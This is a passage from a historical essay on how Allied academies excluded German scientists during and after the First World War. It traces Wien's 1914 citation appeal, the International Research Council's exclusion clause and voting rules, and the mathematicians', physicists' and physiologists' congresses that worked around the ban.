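Wien's appeal went further than the membership disputes, because he wanted to change how physicists wrote up their research. He sent a draft to 21 prominent colleagues on 22 December 1914. He wanted German-speaking physicists to limit their citations of English work and stop publishing in English journals. He also wanted German publishers to print scientific works only in German and to accept translations only of outstanding works. Sixteen physicists eventually signed.

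Wien told the Tübingen physicist Friedrich Paschen that he wanted people to treat German and English work equally, not to cite the English less, and he could not understand how anyone might disagree. Wolff convincingly answers that an author cites a paper to show whose ideas and results he has used, so even an apparently fair quota by nationality makes him misstate whose work he relied on whenever the English have done more of it.

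Only Paschen and Warburg rejected the appeal on principle. Warburg, president of the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, Germany's national measurement laboratory, told Wien curtly that he disapproved of mixing politics with science. When Philipp Lenard accused the laboratory of crediting J. J. Thomson with a German discovery, Warburg replied in print that it would keep giving everyone his due. Heinrich Rubens and Planck, both professors in Berlin, also declined to sign, but told Wien that they did not object to the content. Rubens thought the conduct the appeal called for would come about by itself and that another public statement would be useless. Planck said that politics and science must be kept strictly apart, but Wolff points out that this hardly fits with his agreement with the appeal's aims.

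Wien also had a domestic motive. Before the war he had fought the influence of the Berlin physicists in the German Physical Society and threatened to found a rival body. Nearly half the people he wrote to had been his allies in that dispute, so some of the patriotism came from an old professional grudge. Johannes Stark, who had urged Wien to make the appeal, also acted on his own. He edited a yearbook on radioactivity and told its publisher to take the English names off the title page. The publisher resisted until Stark made him choose between Stark and Ramsay, then removed Ramsay, Marie Curie, Rutherford and Frederick Soddy.

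### The links that held

Einstein completed general relativity in Berlin in November 1915, less than a year after Wien's appeal. English scientists learned about the theory from the wartime papers of Willem de Sitter, an astronomer in Leiden (Goenner, 2016, *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"*). Lorentz and his colleagues in Leiden were in close contact with Einstein and also did original work on the theory. Lorentz's student Johannes Droste independently found the equations for gravity around a single spherical mass, which Karl Schwarzschild had worked out while serving with the German army in Russia. In March 1917 de Sitter described a possible universe that contained no matter, a result that became important in cosmology.

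Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer and a secretary of the Royal Astronomical Society, received them. De Sitter wrote to him about the theory in 1916, and the society's *Monthly Notices* published three long papers by de Sitter, in English, over the next year or so. Eddington was unusually well suited to this because he could follow the mathematics, which few British astronomers could, and because as a Quaker he opposed the war. When Herbert Hall Turner, his counterpart at Oxford, argued in print in 1916 against renewing ties with German scientists, Eddington answered him. In 1918 Eddington wrote the first full account of the theory in English. The following year he led one of two British expeditions to photograph a solar eclipse, and their measurements confirmed the bending of starlight that Freundlich had hoped to test in Russia.

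This is the most famous scientific link of the war, but it was fragile. If de Sitter had written to Turner instead, the papers might have gone no further. Goenner notes that scientists in the countries fighting Germany were much slower to take up the theory, and he has the impression that nearly everyone working on it during the war belonged to a small circle around Einstein.

Before the war, astronomers shared news of comets and new stars through a central telegram office in Kiel, Germany. Observatories in Allied countries could no longer wire Kiel during the war, so the observatory in neutral Copenhagen took over the work. Its director, the Swedish-born Elis Strömgren, had worked in Kiel earlier in his career and was familiar with the service. A telegram gave little beyond an object's position, its brightness and the time of the observation. The recipient could check all of this by pointing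 a telescope at the sky, so he did not need to trust the people who passed it on.

The agreement between governments that paid for the International Geodetic Association, and through it the latitude service, ran out at the end of 1916, and states at war with one another were not going to renew it. Raoul Gautier in Geneva and H. G. van de Sande Bakhuyzen in Leiden therefore organised a reduced association of neutral states, which kept the service alive until a new international body could take it on. Two of the American stations had already closed, but observers at Mizusawa in Japan, Carloforte in Italy and Ukiah in California carried on. Continuity mattered because the Earth's wobble combines a yearly movement with another of about fourteen months, and the two drift in and out of step over roughly six years. A four-year gap in the record would have permanently lost most of a cycle.

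Private letters are harder to assess, because much of the evidence comes from people defending themselves later. In 1922, while declining to write an obituary of a French colleague, the Göttingen mathematician Edmund Landau claimed that his most important ties with England and Italy had never broken during the war. He had also posted every book and paper he published to every French mathematician he had corresponded with, and one of them, the abbé Fouët, thanked him. Landau also claimed that "we in Germany" had never rejected individual enemy scholars. Siegmund-Schultze (2011), in *Opposition to the Boycott of German Mathematics in the Early 1920s*, prints the letter and considers that claim too broad, and Stark's treatment of Rutherford and Curie is enough to refute it. The letter is more believable as an account of Landau's own conduct, partly because he admits how little he got back from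 his French correspondents.

### Why these links and not others

Most of these links ran through a neutral country. De Sitter, Lorentz, Strömgren and Gautier all lived in one, and the American consulate in Munich could forward Wien's letters to England only because the United States was still neutral in early 1915. The IAA could also have had a neutral host, the Dutch academy, but that plan failed. This was probably partly because the IAA had no daily service that anyone would miss, whereas an astronomer who missed a telegram might lose a comet. The IAA's chief value was the standing it gave to the academies that ran it, and Berlin's condition that it should get the association back after the war turned the handover into an argument about that standing.

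Scientific exchange during the war seems to have relied on either routine or personal trust. The telegrams and latitude readings came in a fixed form, so people who disliked each other or had never met could use them. General relativity was new, difficult and German, and de Sitter's reputation and Eddington's goodwill were probably indispensable in getting British readers to spend weeks on it. Lorentz's goodwill kept De Donder in touch, but it could not make up for slow post and a lack of colleagues who might have caught his mistake.

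None of the surviving links carried anything an army could use, and this was the only condition without exceptions. It did not guarantee survival, since cosmic-ray research was equally harmless and still lapsed for lack of people to do it. These are only a handful of cases, and historians know some of them so well because something famous came of them. Many other harmless exchanges may have faded out.

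Weather reports are the clearest test of how military value affected scientific exchange, because almost everything else favoured continuing to share them. Before 1914 the national weather services, including those of countries that later stayed neutral, exchanged readings by telegraph every day in a standard form. But commanders needed to know the wind and visibility for artillery, airships and gas attacks, so the warring governments made the readings secret. Neutral Norway lost the British reports that its forecasters relied on to see storms coming from the west. In 1918 the physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes, who had moved from Leipzig to Bergen the year before, set up a dense network of observing stations in Norway to make up for some of the loss. Using its readings, his group worked out that much of the weather forms along moving boundaries between warm and cold air, which they named fronts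 after the battle fronts of the war.

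## How the Allied academies founded the International Research Council, 1918 to 1919

Allied scientists began planning for peacetime almost two years before the war ended. At the end of 1916 Gaston Darboux, a permanent secretary of the Académie des Sciences in Paris, wrote to Arthur Schuster at the Royal Society to suggest a meeting on how to organise international science after the war. Darboux died a few weeks later. His successor, the mathematician Émile Picard, returned to the idea in July 1917. By then George Ellery Hale had written from the United States with a scheme of his own. The historian Danielle Fauque (2019), in *Reorganizing chemistry after World War I*, traces the postwar organisation of science to the letters Schuster, Picard and Hale exchanged that summer. All three wanted new organisations to replace the old ones, but they disagreed about how to treat the Germans.

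### Picard, Hale and Schuster

Picard, who had lost a son in the war, wrote to Hale in July 1917 that Germans used science as a means of domination and that the Allies should exclude them without compromise. The Belgians agreed. Their country was still occupied, and Allied lists of German crimes began with the killings and the burning of the library at Leuven.

Hale was angry too, but he gave more specific reasons. In a memorandum of September 1917, which MacLeod quotes, he named the part German scientists had played in starting gas warfare and their demand for unrestricted submarine attacks. These, he wrote, "must militate against the early establishment of cordial personal relations" with people whose relatives and friends had been the victims. As the word "early" indicates, Hale was describing a delay. He said he did not want to humiliate German scientists or strike their names from the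 American academy's list of honorary members, as the Paris academy had done with its own. His colleague Robert Millikan described the American academy that month as anxious to avoid anything rash that might spoil relations after the war.

Two other Americans, the astronomer W. W. Campbell and Russell Chittenden of Yale, argued that the German government appointed German professors, so working with them amounted to working with the government. This is a weak argument, since the French state appointed and paid professors too, Picard among them. The complaint about gas is stronger, because German chemists were the first to use it on a large scale. But chemists on both sides were making it by 1917. Charles Moureu, who had directed French research on offensive gases, and William Pope, who had helped Britain manufacture mustard gas, both later helped run the Allied chemistry union.

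Schuster thought that admission should not depend on geopolitics at all. In MacLeod's account, he wanted to take politics out of science and cared mainly about finding a workable way to represent the different disciplines. A nephew of his had been killed in the war and his only son wounded. He was the least able of the three to press his view, because his German birth had made him suspect in London.

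The case for excluding German scientists was professional as well as moral. Before the war they had run many of the shared bureaus and edited the standard reference works. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language* (2013), which follows the boycott through congresses on surgery, eye disease and tuberculosis, describes the whole boycott as an attempt to prevent a return to that dominance, with the Manifesto of the Ninety-Three as its justification. Some Americans shared the resentment. Siegmund-Schultze cites the mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson, whose attack on German influence, "Insidious Scientific Control", appeared in *Science* in 1918.

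The two motives are hard to separate because excluding the Germans served both. Someone who only wanted to avoid shaking hands with a signatory could have asked for a pause of a few years, or for the exclusion of named people. But for French and British bodies to take over the work of German ones, the Germans had to stay away until the new bodies were established. The rules the Allies eventually adopted fit this second aim better.

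### London, October 1918

Travel was too dangerous for the Americans in December 1917, so the French and British met without them at Burlington House, then the Royal Society's home in London. They had not told the Italians, but in January the British ambassador in Rome reported that Rodolfo Lanciani of the Accademia dei Lincei, the Italian academy, had heard of the project and wanted to know why Italy had not been invited. The organisers then opened the talks to the other Allies.

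A British committee spent the early spring of 1918 surveying the prewar international scientific bodies. It treated the International Association of Academies (IAA) as a separate problem, along with the associations for geodesy and earthquake research, which rested on agreements between governments. According to Fauque's lecture slides, *Réorganiser les sciences après la Grande Guerre* (2019), the committee thought the only way forward was to build inter-Allied organisations without the Central Powers and, for some years, without the neutrals.

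In two papers over the summer, Hale proposed that every country set up a national research council like the one in Washington, and that these councils then form an international federation. His plans were still largely military, and he imagined the academies sitting beside the technical branches of the armed forces. On 30 September the Académie des Sciences approved its own resolutions, which called for excluding the enemy states from all international associations and for making new agreements as soon as circumstances allowed.

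Thirty-three delegates from eight countries met at the Royal Society from 9 to 11 October. Twelve were British, seven French, six American, three Belgian and two Japanese, and Italy, Brazil and Serbia sent one each. MacLeod counts a ninth country, Portugal, which was invited but does not appear in Fauque's figures. J. J. Thomson, who four years earlier had signed the letter in *The Times* against a war with Germany, chaired the meeting.

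The delegates used the French resolutions as the preamble to their own. They appointed a committee of enquiry, drawn only from the Allied academies, to work out a general plan, and set up two specialist committees for astronomy and geophysics. They also issued a declaration to the press, which the cable services carried as far as New Zealand. The version in the Northern Advocate's *Scientists' Repudiation* (1918) ran under the line "Cut adrift from murderers". In it, the academies announced that they would not renew personal relations with the enemy until he renounced "the atrocious policy of murders and outrages". The Waikato Times' *Scientists' Decision* (1918) has slightly different wording but the same condition.

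That condition implied that the break could end. No German scientist could meet it on his own, even by disowning the manifesto, because only his government could renounce its policies.

### Paris, November 1918

The German government that had fought the war was gone within a month. The Kaiser abdicated on 9 November and Germany became a republic. The armistice followed on the 11th, the same day the Académie des Sciences elected Marshal Foch, the Allied commander, as a member. When the delegates met again in Paris on 26 November, they were more interested in building the organisation than in asking whether the new republic had met the condition they had set in London. The historian Schroeder-Gudehus (2022) writes that the academies prolonged the quarrel beyond the armistice and the peace treaty by going ahead with their plan.

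This meeting was larger, with 46 delegates. France had twelve, Britain nine, the United States six, and Italy and Romania five each. The rest came from Belgium, Japan, Serbia, Poland and Brazil. SNAC's archival catalogue entry *Académie des sciences (France)* lists among those who attended the mathematician Paul Painlevé, who had been prime minister of France a year before. MacLeod writes of 47 countries at Paris, many of them neutral, but this must be a mistake. The neutrals he names match a list of countries that the organisers drew up for invitation the following May.

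The catalogue record for the conference proceedings, the Académie des sciences' *Conférence interalliée des académies scientifiques* (1918), lists the exclusion of the Central Empires as a subject of debate, along with the new unions, reference bibliographies and international laboratories. The delegates turned the committee of enquiry into the International Research Council (IRC). They then reviewed the astronomers' draft statutes article by article, using them as a basis for the IRC's rules and as a model for all future unions.

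Fauque reports that the delegates argued at length over excluding the Central Powers and refusing to admit neutrals at once, which they called questions of principle. Picard defended both policies, with support from the French geodesist Charles Lallemand, the Belgian astronomer Georges Lecointe and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra. The conference then elected an executive committee of five, with Picard as president, Schuster as secretary, and Hale, Lecointe and Volterra as vice-presidents. Three of the five had just argued for exclusion. Schuster had argued against it, but as secretary he became its chief administrator.

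In 1919 the new order's policy and most of its important posts were French, though Hale supplied much of the design. MacLeod describes the order as American-led and English-speaking, which may be true of where it was heading.

Soon after the war ended, about 200 members of academies in the neutral countries appealed to their Allied colleagues to cooperate, so that science would not divide, "for the first time and for an indefinite period, into hostile political camps" (quoted in *IUGG*, Ismail-Zadeh and Joselyn's 2019 history of the geodesy and geophysics union). The signatories had practical as well as principled reasons, since many of them had studied and published in Germany and kept up their wartime links there. They had no vote at any of the three conferences.

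The Paris academy judged its German members individually during the war. In 1919 a writer in *Nature* praised it for keeping one German foreign associate, nine German corresponding members and two Austrians on its list throughout the war. In 1915 it had expelled four men, each for a document he had signed. The exclusion that Picard got adopted in 1918 applied to whole countries, so even the Germans still on his own academy's list could not represent Germany at a congress.

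### The rules adopted at Brussels

The founding assembly opened in Brussels on 18 July 1919, three weeks after the signing of the Treaty of Versailles, with 225 delegates from twelve nations. They debated the IRC's statutes on 19, 22 and 25 July and approved them on the 25th. The IRC was to coordinate international work in the sciences, start new unions, act directly in fields without one, and approach governments when it needed their help. It would be based in Brussels and hold a general assembly there every three years.

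Membership was open to the Allied countries from the start. The exclusion clause kept out Germany, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire. Any other country needed the approval of three-quarters of the existing members. According to MacLeod, the French and Belgian delegates insisted on this threshold, and the assembly adopted it before any neutral had joined so that neutrals could not vote to admit Germany or Austria.

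The dates support his account. On 28 July, three days after approving the statutes, the assembly voted unanimously to invite thirteen more countries. The notes to the statutes in the International Research Council's *International de Recherches Council* (1928) list China, Siam, Czechoslovakia, Argentina, Chile, Denmark, Spain, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland. The neutral countries joined quickly, but others had already set the organisation's rules.

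Votes in the general assembly depended on population. A country with fewer than five million inhabitants had one vote, and the number rose by one for each further five million, up to five votes for a country with more than twenty million. Larger countries also paid higher dues. Changing the statutes required two-thirds of the votes.

Under a two-thirds rule, a change needs at least two votes in favour for every vote against. Based on home population, France had five votes and Belgium two. The five neutral countries with the closest ties to German science also had seven in total: two each for the Netherlands and Sweden, and one each for Denmark, Norway and Switzerland. They would have needed another seven votes to outvote France and Belgium.

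Suppose that Poland, with five votes, and Romania, with four, had sided with France and Belgium. Poland and Romania both had reason to fear a German revival, and both were at the Paris conference. The four countries would have had 16 votes. If the other great powers in the IRC (Britain, the United States, Italy and Japan) had all joined the five neutrals, those nine countries would have had 27 votes. That is 63% of the total, but two votes short of what they needed to change the exclusion clause.

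Even after repeal, a former enemy would still have had to apply like any other outsider, and four refusals among the twelve members could have kept it out. If all thirteen invited countries had joined the original twelve, seven refusals out of 25 would have been enough.

The calendar also favoured the status quo. A proposal that failed at one general assembly would normally wait three years for the next, and the founders meant the statutes to stand for twelve years, until a review in 1931. (Members repealed the clause at a special assembly in June 1926.) None of these rules referred to the condition the academies had announced in London. Whatever a German government renounced, the outcome would still depend on whether France, Belgium and a few others were willing to change their votes.

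High thresholds have a reasonable defence. The founders of a new body usually want to protect it from a sudden change of course, and in July 1919 Belgian scientists had been free of German occupation for only eight months. If the IRC had admitted the Germans by a simple majority over Belgian protests, the Belgians might have walked out. But the same rules would make the exclusion just as hard to reverse after feelings had cooled.

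### The unions

The unions for individual disciplines could not decide for themselves which countries to admit. The second article of the International Astronomical Union's *Statutes of Convention* made the admission of countries "subject to the Regulations of the International Research Council", and the same held for the other unions because they followed a common pattern. Even if every astronomer in the union had wanted to admit Germany, they could not have done so while the IRC kept it out. Fox, in *The International Research Council and Its Unions, 1919-1931*, adds that the organisers banned the use of German at congresses.

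The assembly at Brussels approved unions for astronomy, for geodesy and geophysics, and for chemistry. Fox counts four unions rather than three, probably because others were already partly formed. Fauque lists five unions with officers, including those for radio science and biology, and all five presidents were French. In the astronomical union, 21 Frenchmen held 69 of the 287 commission places. Unions for mathematics, physics and geography followed over the next six years.

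### Chemistry

Chemistry is the clearest example of what the new rules replaced, because chemists already had a working international body. The French chemist Albin Haller brought about the International Association of Chemical Societies in 1911. The presidents of the three great European societies attended its founding meeting in Paris: Auguste Béhal for France, William Ramsay for Britain and Wilhelm Ostwald for Germany. (By the end of 1914, Ostwald and Ramsay were on opposite sides of the quarrel over the manifesto.) By 1914 the association had 14 member societies and a programme of shared problems, such as naming compounds, atomic weights and the format of publications. Ernest Solvay, who had paid for the physicists' conferences, endowed it for 29 years on condition that its secretariat was in Brussels.

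Haller was still the association's president when the war ended. At the Paris conference he chaired a new committee of six Allied chemists, and he had to propose that the association dissolve and return Solvay's money. He wanted to replace it with a very similar body made up of the Allied chemical societies, which approved neutrals could join later. Solvay was willing to transfer the funds if the headquarters stayed in Brussels.

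A rival plan came from industry. The British and French societies of industrial chemistry had worked together during the war and wanted to continue, covering patents and commercial exchanges as well as nomenclature. In April 1919 they brought 43 chemists to Paris: 21 French, nine American, six British, six Italian and one Belgian. The meeting voted for a confederation with its headquarters in the French industrial society's building, Moureu as president and the society's secretary, Jean Gérard, as secretary general. Fauque finds it hard to avoid the impression of a French coup. The stated aims included an explicit wish to end German dominance, through an inter-Allied bibliographical journal that would free chemists from the German ones.

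The IRC's executive committee, which had no chemist on it, asked the two groups to merge. On 22 July, at the Belgian academy, Haller reported how the 14 societies had answered his proposal to dissolve the old association and start again without the Central Powers. Seven of the eleven that replied had agreed. Haller relied on this majority of the votes cast, although seven was only half of the membership. The meeting endorsed the dissolution.

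Haller then declined to lead the new body, pleading his age, and gave the floor to Moureu. The chemists changed "Confederation" to "Union" and went through seven versions of their statutes. On 28 July the general assembly unanimously approved all the unions without anyone reading the statutes aloud. A few days later Haller wrote to Solvay that he had tried hard to persuade his colleagues and had failed, and the new union never received Solvay's money.

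The union continued much of the old association's work. When it met in Rome in June 1920, it formally adopted the prewar programme, so the chemists went back to nomenclature and atomic weights without the German Chemical Society.

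## The boycott in practice and the ways round it, 1919 to 1925

The exclusion clause bound only the IRC and its unions, but in the first years after the war most organisers of international congresses kept Germans out whether it applied to them or not. Iaria and colleagues use a count by the German physicist Karl Kerkhof, according to which Germans were shut out of every international congress in 1919, about 85% in 1920, 60% in 1921 and 1922, and 50% in 1924 and 1925. They give no figure for 1923. The number of congresses also rose, from fewer than 20 in 1919 to 110 in 1926, so a German scientist's chances of meeting foreign colleagues grew faster than the percentages suggest.

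Kerkhof was partisan. Flachowsky's *Europäische Großraumwissenschaft unter deutscher Hegemonie* describes him as the head of a national office for scientific reporting, who from 1919 saw it as his job to mobilise the German authorities against the victors' science policy. He published the figures in November 1940, five months after the fall of France, in an article in which he accused the Allied organisations of cultural imperialism and looked forward to a new order in international science. The usual count of congresses before 1914 also comes from a journal he edited.

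Still, the trend is believable. Kerkhof had strong reason to make the boycott look total and lasting, yet his own figures show the share of closed congresses halving within five years. The cases that historians have studied separately also fit. The mathematicians excluded Germans from their congresses in 1920 and 1924, while the physiologists excluded them in 1920 but admitted them in 1923. The exact percentages are less reliable, because they cover only large congresses, give a modest specialist meeting the same weight as a huge one, and depend on what Kerkhof meant by "closed".

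In another of his tables, France's share of the congresses held in France, Belgium, Germany and Austria rose from a quarter in 1901–1914 to half in 1919–1932. Germany's share fell from a third to a sixth, even though the later period includes several years after the boycott had ended.

Doctors and historians also joined the boycott. In 1920 Allied physicians founded an International Union against Tuberculosis in Paris to replace an association set up in Berlin in 1902, and according to *The boycott against German scientists and the German language*, its only official languages were French and English. The humanities got their own federation of academies in 1919, the Union Académique Internationale. Schappacher (2022), in *Framing Global Mathematics*, notes that its statutes excluded no one by name, but its founders made clear that Germans would not be admitted. Its first president, the Belgian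 medievalist Henri Pirenne, had spent part of the war as a prisoner in Germany. German historians were still unwelcome at the 1923 congress in Brussels. According to the German historians' association (VHD, 2023), the next congress to receive them after London in 1913 was Oslo in 1928, 15 years later. The humanities therefore excluded Germans much as the sciences did, but without a written rule, which suggests that repealing the IRC's clause would not have been enough by itself to bring the Germans back.

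### Strasbourg, 1920

The mathematicians already had an invitation to Stockholm, where the Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler was to have hosted the cancelled 1916 congress. Those who met in Brussels in July 1919 came from only five countries (Belgium, France, Italy, Britain and Serbia), too few to found a union. They decided to hold a congress in 1920, in Strasbourg if possible.

The mathematicians' congress met in September 1920 in the main building of the University of Strasbourg. Germany had annexed the city after the war of 1870 to 1871, and France had recovered it in November 1918. Prussian artillery had destroyed the city's great library in 1870, 44 years before German soldiers burned the one at Leuven. After the annexation, Germany built the university as a showpiece, paid for largely out of French reparations, and lined the roof of the main building with statues of Protestant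 reformers and German scholars. The University of Seville's *Mathematics knows no other homeland than the realm of culture* (2018) quotes Émile Picard, president of the IRC, as saying in 1920 that "our successors will see" whether enough time had passed to resume the relations the war had broken. The delegates founded the International Mathematical Union and elected the Belgian Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin as its president.

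Mittag-Leffler never accepted Strasbourg as a proper congress in the series. His colleague Niels Erik Nørlund, from neutral Denmark, did attend. By Mittag-Leffler's account, he went to change one word of the title. Nørlund wanted a congress "de mathématiciens" (of mathematicians) rather than "des mathématiciens" (of the mathematicians), because so many were missing. The congress agreed, and the first printed report used the new wording, but Picard later went back to "des" in the published proceedings. Siegmund-Schultze points out that Mittag-Leffler had told the story a little differently in 1920, with "mathématiques" as the disputed word.

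The figures that Iaria and colleagues took from the congress proceedings show who came:

| Congress | Germany | France | Britain | United States | Canada | Italy | Switzerland | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 1912 | 70 | 45 | 270 | 87 | 5 | 41 | 10 | 181 | 709 |
| Strasbourg, 1920 | 0 | 112 | 11 | 15 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 99 | 257 |
| Toronto, 1924 | 0 | 45 | 93 | 270 | 118 | 15 | 5 | 80 | 626 |

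Strasbourg drew little more than a third as many people as Cambridge, and 44% of them were French. The absence of Germans accounts for only a small part of the fall. Only 11 people came from Britain, though 33 had gone as far as Rome in 1908. Some people may have stayed away on principle, but travel in 1920 was also slow and expensive, and we can't tell from the attendance figures how much each reason mattered.

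### Toronto, 1924

At Strasbourg two American delegates, Leonard Dickson and Luther Eisenhart, offered to hold the next congress in New York. The plan failed because most American mathematicians and politicians would not support a congress that excluded the Central Powers. By 1922 John Charles Fields of Toronto, who later endowed the Fields Medal, had offered to organise it in Canada instead.

Historians disagree about how early the Americans turned against the policy. In a 1938 history of the American Mathematical Society, Raymond Archibald blamed the new union's provisional secretaries for choosing Strasbourg without consulting the United States or Britain. Schappacher doubts this, because British mathematicians were at the Brussels meeting, the whole assembly made the choice, and no American who followed the IRC could have missed its policy. He thinks Archibald attributed to 1919 an anger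 that developed later. Dickson and Eisenhart's offer to host the next congress in New York supports him, since they would hardly have made it if American feeling against the policy had already been strong.

The best-known refusal came from the English mathematician G. H. Hardy. In September 1921 he attended the German mathematicians' annual meeting in Jena, and wrote from there to Mittag-Leffler that he was "in no circumstances prepared to take part" in any congress that shut out particular countries, whether the reasons were good or bad. He stayed away from the 1924 congress, as did Oswald Veblen of Princeton and William Osgood of Harvard. The American applied mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson told Fields that every mathematician at Harvard had stayed away. Fields replied that the most eminent of them, George Birkhoff, had been on a lecture tour in California.

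These refusals kept some famous names away from Toronto, but 270 Americans still came, three times as many as had gone to Cambridge in 1912, though Toronto was much easier to reach. Those who attended did more to change the policy than those who stayed away. The congress passed a resolution, initiated by the American Mathematical Society's representatives, in favour of lifting the ban, though only the IRC could do so. The plan to hold the next congress in Belgium fell through almost at once. Italy hosted it instead, at Bologna in 1928, and German mathematicians returned.

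### Landau and Wilson

Edmund Landau's letter of March 1922 and Wilson's of December 1924 are useful because neither man was writing for the public. Mittag-Leffler had asked Landau to write an obituary of the French mathematician Camille Jordan for his journal *Acta Mathematica*, and openly told him that an article by a German would help to restore international relations.

Landau first gave professional reasons for refusing. He had never read Jordan's main book, and Jordan had never sent him a paper in return for hundreds of mailings since 1899. He hardly knew the French literature after 1914 and would have to read up on everything. His other reasons were political. As far as he could see, Germans had long since restored relations with the leading people in England, America, Poland and Italy, and with the rest of the scientific world except France. He thought it was not for him or other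 Germans to make the first move. He called the Strasbourg congress scandalous and said his dignity had forced him to stop posting his work to French colleagues at about that time.

It is hard to know how typical Landau was. Göttingen was a world centre of mathematics, so foreigners had good reason to keep writing to a professor there. A less famous German who depended on congresses to meet people would have felt the exclusion more. But even he had lost touch with French mathematics, and by 1922 his own pride was helping prolong the separation. Mittag-Leffler answered that he found the refusal very natural.

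Wilson took the opposite side in a letter to Picard. He wrote that he had never liked the Germans and had chosen to study in Paris because he preferred the French. If he had to choose, he would rather have a congress with the French alone, but he wanted the congresses open to both.

He divided American mathematicians into three groups. A very small one shared his preference, a larger minority would accept losing the French to have the Germans, and the majority wanted both. At Toronto he had joined an informal discussion among a dozen leading Americans. Only one of them, whom Siegmund-Schultze identifies as Virgil Snyder, a former student of Felix Klein in Göttingen, did not care whether admitting Germans drove the French away. Everyone else who spoke wanted both nations at the same congress, even if their mathematicians did not talk to each other.

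Siegmund-Schultze reads the letter as strong evidence of American feeling, because even someone as hostile to Germany as Wilson wanted the ban to end. That is a fair reading, but Wilson also admits that he didn't voice his own preference at the discussion because the others were almost unanimous. Others may have kept quiet too, so support for a wholly open congress could have been a little weaker than it seemed.

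Apart from the question of the Germans, Wilson thought the IRC itself was "possibly, though not surely, a bad thing" for cooperation, because it made people attend as representatives of their countries. He argued that when two sides were on bad terms, it was best to avoid anything that strengthened either side's sense of itself as a group, and to let each scientist come as an individual. He reminded Picard that the American South still voted as a bloc nearly 60 years after the Civil War. He thought French and German scientists might need 30 to 50 years to become cordial, but could sit in the same congress long before that.

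He also predicted that physicists would hold truly international congresses before mathematicians did, because physics had no union under the IRC. A physics union did exist, but it did so little that his mistake is easy to understand.

### Physics without the Germans

The Solvay conferences in Brussels had no exclusion clause, because a committee under Hendrik Lorentz chose whom to invite. In January 1919 Lorentz wrote to Ernest Solvay, asking him not to exclude Germans formally. He hoped a new generation could attend, and perhaps older scholars who sincerely regretted what had happened. Bacciagaluppi and Valentini's *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads* quotes the letter, in which Lorentz singled out Albert Einstein as "not 'German' in the sense" that people then often gave the word.

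Anti-German feeling in Belgium left Lorentz little room to invite German scientists. In 1919 the astronomer Georges Lecointe, a vice-president of the IRC, published an attack on the German intellectuals for prostituting science. No scientist working in Germany or Austria took part in the Solvay conferences of 1921 or 1924. The organisers made exceptions for Austrians working in neutral countries. Paul Ehrenfest, Lorentz's successor in Leiden, came in 1921, though his attendance was in doubt until the last moment. In 1924 the organisers invited Erwin Schrödinger, who was then in Zurich.

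Einstein was the only scientist working in Germany whom the organisers were willing to invite. Ten Hagen writes that he refused in both 1921 and 1924 in protest at the exclusion of his colleagues. Iaria and colleagues say that he declined in 1921 for personal reasons and protested only in 1924. Their account fits his movements better, since in April 1921 he was in the United States raising money for the planned Hebrew University in Jerusalem.

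In between, Einstein visited Paris in the spring of 1922. The French physicist Paul Langevin arranged the visit, partly to bring French and German scientists together again, and Einstein was the first German scholar in years to appear in public there. Belgian newspapers, which had largely ignored him or sneered at his nationality, mentioned him in nearly 500 articles that year, up from well over 50 the year before. Ten Hagen argues that the visit helped to repair relations, but it may have done more for Einstein than for his German colleagues, because reporters who warmed to him tended to describe him as really Swiss or Jewish, or as an exceptional German.

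The improvement did not last. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to enforce reparations payments. Edmond van Aubel, a Belgian on the Solvay committee, objected that year to inviting Einstein and resigned when the others decided to go ahead, though they seem to have persuaded him to stay. Einstein then told Lorentz that he would not come while his German colleagues were excluded, and asked him to make sure that no invitation was sent. Niels Bohr also declined, apparently for the same reason, so the 1924 conference went ahead without two of the leading quantum theorists.

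The physicists handled their union differently, agreeing informally to keep it basically dormant until Germans could join, as Navarro recounts in *International scientific institutions between war and peace*. The American physicist Robert Millikan later described it as "purposely quiescent". A group from the Allied countries and a few others drafted the union's statutes in 1922, and an assembly in Paris approved them in December 1923. According to Lalli and Navarro, 16 countries sent representatives. The members made the British physicist William Henry Bragg president.

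Millikan wrote that in 1931 to Max von Laue, a German he was hoping to recruit, so he had a motive for putting it kindly. But the union's financial accounts support him. Navarro's *The “Happy Thirties?”* reports that over eight years the union spent only about a tenth of the dues it collected, roughly what it earned in bank interest. The union may also have been inactive simply because physicists had less need of one than astronomers, who had to share observations from around the world, so keeping it inactive did physicists little harm. It stayed weak in the 1930s even when its leaders were trying hard to revive it.

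### Edinburgh, 1923

In 1922 the IRC's neutral members proposed inviting scientists from the Central Powers, but the Allied majority rejected the proposal. That August the Australian National Research Council agreed unanimously that the ban should end and resolved to raise the matter in London, according to the New Zealand Times' *Ex-Enemy Scientists* (1922). But the IRC's voting rules gave the French and Belgians a near veto, so scientists who wanted to meet German colleagues soon had to do so outside the IRC.

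The physiologists were well placed to get round the boycott. They had been holding congresses since 1889 without a union, so the IRC had no say over them, and each host decided whom to invite. The French hosts of the 1920 congress in Paris left out the defeated countries, but the next host, Edward Sharpey-Schafer, the professor of physiology at Edinburgh, invited everyone. It was hard to accuse him of taking the war lightly, because he had lost two sons in it and had added the name Sharpey to his own after the death of the second, John Sharpey.

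Cervero's *Science and politics* draws on papers he found in the Edinburgh department's library. Belgian and French physiologists threatened to stay away from the Edinburgh congress if Germans came. In January 1923, the month the Ruhr occupation began, the American Physiological Society wrote in support of an open congress. Sharpey-Schafer kept the congress open to Germans, and some of the French and Belgians stayed away. A women's student association that was lending its hostels to delegates promised to try to "divide the Germans from the French". More than 400 people attended, including the Germans Otto Frank and Max von Frey, Ivan Pavlov from Soviet Russia and several present or future Nobel laureates. John Macleod of Toronto gave the main lecture, on insulin, which his laboratory had first used to treat diabetic patients the year before.

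Sharpey-Schafer succeeded because he could do without the people who objected. He had American support, a programme that few physiologists would want to miss, and no body that could overrule him. An officer of one of the IRC's unions could not have done the same.

### Mechanics, chemistry and a Swedish journal

Specialists in applied mechanics, who studied subjects such as airflow over wings and the strength of materials, went further and built a permanent series of congresses. In 1922 Theodore von Kármán, a Hungarian professor at Aachen in Germany, and the Italian mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita called an informal meeting at Innsbruck, Austria. It went well enough that a full congress followed in 1924 at Delft, in the neutral Netherlands. By the end of the decade these congresses were livelier than many of the IRC's unions.

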